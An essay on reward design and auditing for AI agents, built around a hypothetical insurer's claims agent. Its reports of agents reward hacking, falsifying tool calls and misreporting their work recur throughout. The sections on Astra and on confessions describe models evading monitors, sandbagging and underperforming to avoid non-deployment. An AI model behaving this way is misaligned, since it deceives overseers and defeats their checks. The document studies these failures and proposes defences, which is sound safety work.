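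Agents already write favourable accounts of dubious work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and measures how often agents exploit them. Two automated judges agreed that agents had reward hacked in 681 runs, meaning they raised their scores without doing the task as intended. Another model read what the agents had written in those runs and found that in 291 (42.7%), the agent had identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113, the agent had questioned the validity of the shortcut or the method. A reward for clear, confident explanations could well favour the agents that presented the shortcut as a success over those that questioned it, although *BAITBENCH* doesn't test such a reward.

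The insurer could require the agent to state its reason before the harness runs the call, then check the factual parts against the trace. This would catch a reason that cites a nonexistent approval. It can't show that the reason came before the decision, because the harness can timestamp text but not a choice inside the model.

A stronger test is to change the cited evidence and rerun the agent, as described earlier for the fraud report. Rerunning every training attempt several times would be expensive, so an insurer would probably test only a random sample. The sample would have to be unpredictable, or the agent could learn to behave differently on the sampled attempts.

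### Keeping the model away from its own scorecard

A reward can use the agent's summary of its work or the harness's record of it. If the reward uses the summary, the agent can earn credit for a fraud check by writing that it ran one, which nearly always takes less work than running it. To earn that credit from the harness record, the agent has to call the fraud service.

An agent can still exploit a reward based on harness records, for example by refusing or padding. But it has to do so through its actions or omissions, which an auditor can find in the trace as, say, ten identical lookups or a run with no payment. When the reward is based on self-reports, the agent exploits it through the same text that the auditor would read for an explanation.

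A model can end up writing the record it is scored on without anyone intending it. The training software that Verma used gave the reward program only the text of the run and the correct answer. The program had to find the tool calls and replies in that text by their markers, and use them to determine whether the answer was grounded and how many searches the agent had made. A model could write a passage in the format of a search result, and the program would count it as retrieved evidence. Verma doesn't report that this happened, but it seems worth preventing, because METR found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified tool calls in their transcripts.

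The remedy is an independent recorder, such as a checkpoint that writes to storage the agent can't reach. The reward program should read only this record. The training software also has to discard anything in the model's own output that looks like a tool reply.

Even this record contains text that the agent chose, because the recorder copies the arguments of each call. If the agent pays 2,400 euros without approval and adds the note "approved by manager", the entry is authentic but the note is false. The reward program therefore has to read approvals from the approval system. The recorder may also have a fault, such as logging "success" when a call times out. Few ordinary users would trigger this fault, but a model in training makes thousands of attempts and may learn to rely on it.

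### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

Verma's search agent shows how a reward with several parts can hide a failure. The reward added five terms: answer correctness, grounding, and penalties for tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. The correctness term was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

At training step 500, the agent answered an average of 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. At step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding score was around 88%, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. By step 1,302, the run had collapsed into overlong, truncated output. Doubling the permitted length didn't prevent another collapse at step 1,416.

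Verma concludes that the agent had learned to earn the points for good behaviour without doing the harder work of answering correctly. This is plausible, but part of the drop of about seven points could be chance if the two averages come from early tests in the project. Those tests had only about 36 questions per dataset, so an accuracy near 50% could be off by 16 points in either direction. Chance is a less likely explanation for the later collapses.

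Recording each component separately would have helped only partly, because the grounding score looked excellent while accuracy fell. That score compared the answer's words with those in the retrieved passages, so a wrong answer could score well. The problem showed up in exact accuracy on held-out questions, which wasn't part of the reward.

Verma now logs both kinds of measure for every run. One line contains the reward components, the queries, the number of tool calls, the documents retrieved, whether the agent changed its query after a failed search, and the type of failure. The insurer could similarly set an alarm that goes off if compliance rises during training while the share of claims settled correctly in the test database falls.

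Verma's remedy for the reward itself is to make the behaviour terms depend on correctness:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$B$ is the sum of the four behaviour terms. Its multiplier is 0.73 when $F_1$ is 1, 0.31 when $F_1$ is 0.5 and 0 for a completely wrong answer, which now earns nothing even if its text looks grounded. In Verma's comparison, the version without this multiplier kept running but performed worse and declined. Verma warns that the method, like other reward gates, fails when nearly every answer is wrong.

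The multiplier also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so an agent that is going to fail anyway can repeat its searches without penalty. An insurer that handled compliance this way would stop penalising unapproved payments in runs with a wrong final answer. Penalties for broken rules should therefore apply to every run.

The other drawback is that the reward gives the agent no reason to leave good evidence in failed runs, which are the ones auditors mostly investigate. This also affects TRACER, whose reward is zero for every wrong answer. The insurer could reward traceability in failed runs too, but this would partly restore the incentive that the multiplier removed. It would be safest to reward only what the harness can verify, such as passing on the task's identifier in a hand-off.

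### Rewarding the chain of thought

Rewarding a model for what its chain of thought says can make the chain of thought less informative, because the model may learn to write reasoning that earns the reward, regardless of what led to its action. OpenAI's post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes this kind of direct grading as one of the clearest risks to monitorability, which is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect misconduct.

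The most direct recent evidence is less alarming than the argument. OpenAI accidentally exposed chains of thought to automated graders during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. It presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with its analysis. OpenAI still aims to keep chains of thought out of grading and says it is improving its internal processes to prevent further accidents.

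An insurer could easily make the same mistake. If a language model judges whole traces that include the chain of thought during training, the reward depends on the reasoning even though nobody chose to reward it. The harness should remove the chain of thought from the judge's copy and keep it in the auditor's. The reward may still affect the chain of thought, since the same model writes both the reasoning and the output that earns the reward.

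Monitorability can also decline from one version of a model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

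These findings come largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, and saw no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

The findings also don't show that OpenAI rewarded the reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly, which lets it do more computation without writing text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the prospect of other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. An insurer that relied on the chain of thought to explain payments could lose much of that explanation when the model is updated.

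### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes a different use of self-reports in training. After the model answers, it receives another message requesting a report on its own compliance. In the report, the model lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

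A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. An agent that cheated can therefore keep the reward it gained by cheating and get more for admitting it.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why this might work even with a judge that the model can fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking them earns more. In the confession, the model can claim success and perhaps fool the judge again with a probability of 50%, or it can show how it tricked the tests. Honesty earns more if

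$$p_{\text{honest}} > p_{\text{denial}},$$

where the two sides are the probabilities that the judge accepts an honest admission and a false denial. An admission that points to the offending line is easy to check, so the left side should be high.

OpenAI tested this by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking against a weak judge. In one task, the model had to write a letter that alternated between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real length, and the judge increasingly accepted the false counts. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more honest, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. The experiment had no comparison run that trained only the main answer. The model may also have become better at recognising its own tricks by using them.

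Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all runs, so the share of violations that the model concealed or missed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of runs, but 5.5% if it misbehaved in 80%.

Most of the missed violations came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its mistake. This seriously limits how much an auditor can rely on confessions. If the fraud-check agent misread "two earlier cases" as "no earlier cases", its confession would not report the error.

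The argument for honesty is also weaker for quiet failures. If an agent skips one of thirty files and reports full compliance, the judge can refute the claim only by checking the files, which is the work a confession is supposed to save. The judge is therefore likely to accept the denial. The insurer could make this less likely by giving the judge the harness record, at least for failures that the record would show.

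A later, somewhat improved version of the training made the model more likely to admit misconduct on most tests, but results appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. The model had been told that it wouldn't be deployed if it reached a certain score. It admitted that it had given wrong answers, but often didn't say that it wanted to stay below that score. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, but whether an error was deliberate matters a great deal to an auditor.

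They also compared confessions with the chain of thought as evidence for a monitor. In many of the tests, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. Several of those tests measured the influence of a hint or a bias, which confessions aren't designed to report. A confession also covers only the questions in its fixed format, while a chain of thought may reveal a problem that nobody asked about. However, confessions worked even when the model had written no chain of thought.

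A small informal replication with an 8-billion-parameter model also found that confessions became more honest during training. The replication rewarded confessions based on the true word counts, so it didn't test whether they stay honest when the model can fool the judge. When the model was instructed to always claim full compliance, it confessed honestly in only about 3% of the runs where it broke the rules.

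For the insurer, a confession could direct an auditor to the entries that deserve attention, but it remains a self-report. If the insurer used confessed violations as bad examples in the next round of training, admitting a violation would lower the model's reward for that conduct. The rewards for honesty and conduct would then no longer be separate, which would remove the model's incentive to confess.

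### Tests for a trained model

Before the insurer deploys a trained claims agent, it should test the agent on rules that weren't used in training, not just on new amounts under old rules. An agent trained with a limit of 1,000 euros could face a limit of 500 in one test and 2,000 in another. If it has only memorised the old limit, it will pay 800 euros without approval in the first test and ask needlessly for approval of 1,500 in the second. As in training, the tests should pair each forbidden action with a permitted counterpart.

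The record for these tests should come from software that wasn't used in training, so that an agent that has learned to exploit a fault in one recorder will probably lose its advantage. The insurer should compare this record with the final state of the test database and the test bank account, where it knows every effect of the agent's actions. It should also have someone else write new compliance checks from the original rules, since rerunning the training checks would repeat their errors.

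Auditors are the final judges of whether the traces are auditable. The insurer could give them traces from before and after training, without saying which are which, and ask the five questions of a verdict about one action in each trace. Some traces should contain planted violations, and some should come from failed runs. The insurer would measure how often the auditors answer correctly and how long they take. Half of the auditors could work without the agent's own summaries and reasons. If they do better than the other half, the agent's text is misleading people.

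Such a test can detect only large differences unless the sample is large. By Verma's figures for accuracies near 50%, the uncertainty is about ±10 percentage points with a sample of 100 and about ±4 with 500. At 20 minutes a trace, one auditor would need about 167 hours to review 500 traces.

Finally, the insurer needs measures that aren't part of any reward. These could include how often the agent refuses, asks a person, runs an optional check, or claims to have read files it never opened. If compliance and false claims of completeness both rose, that would suggest the training had improved the agent's score more than its conduct.

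These measures also must not be used to choose between versions of the model. Verma first chose versions by their results on about 36 questions per dataset. The best one answered 66.7% of the general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA correctly, but 55.6% when tested on 500 questions. An insurer that tried twenty versions and kept the one that made the fewest false claims would probably also be choosing partly by luck, and would need fresh cases to measure how often that version makes them.
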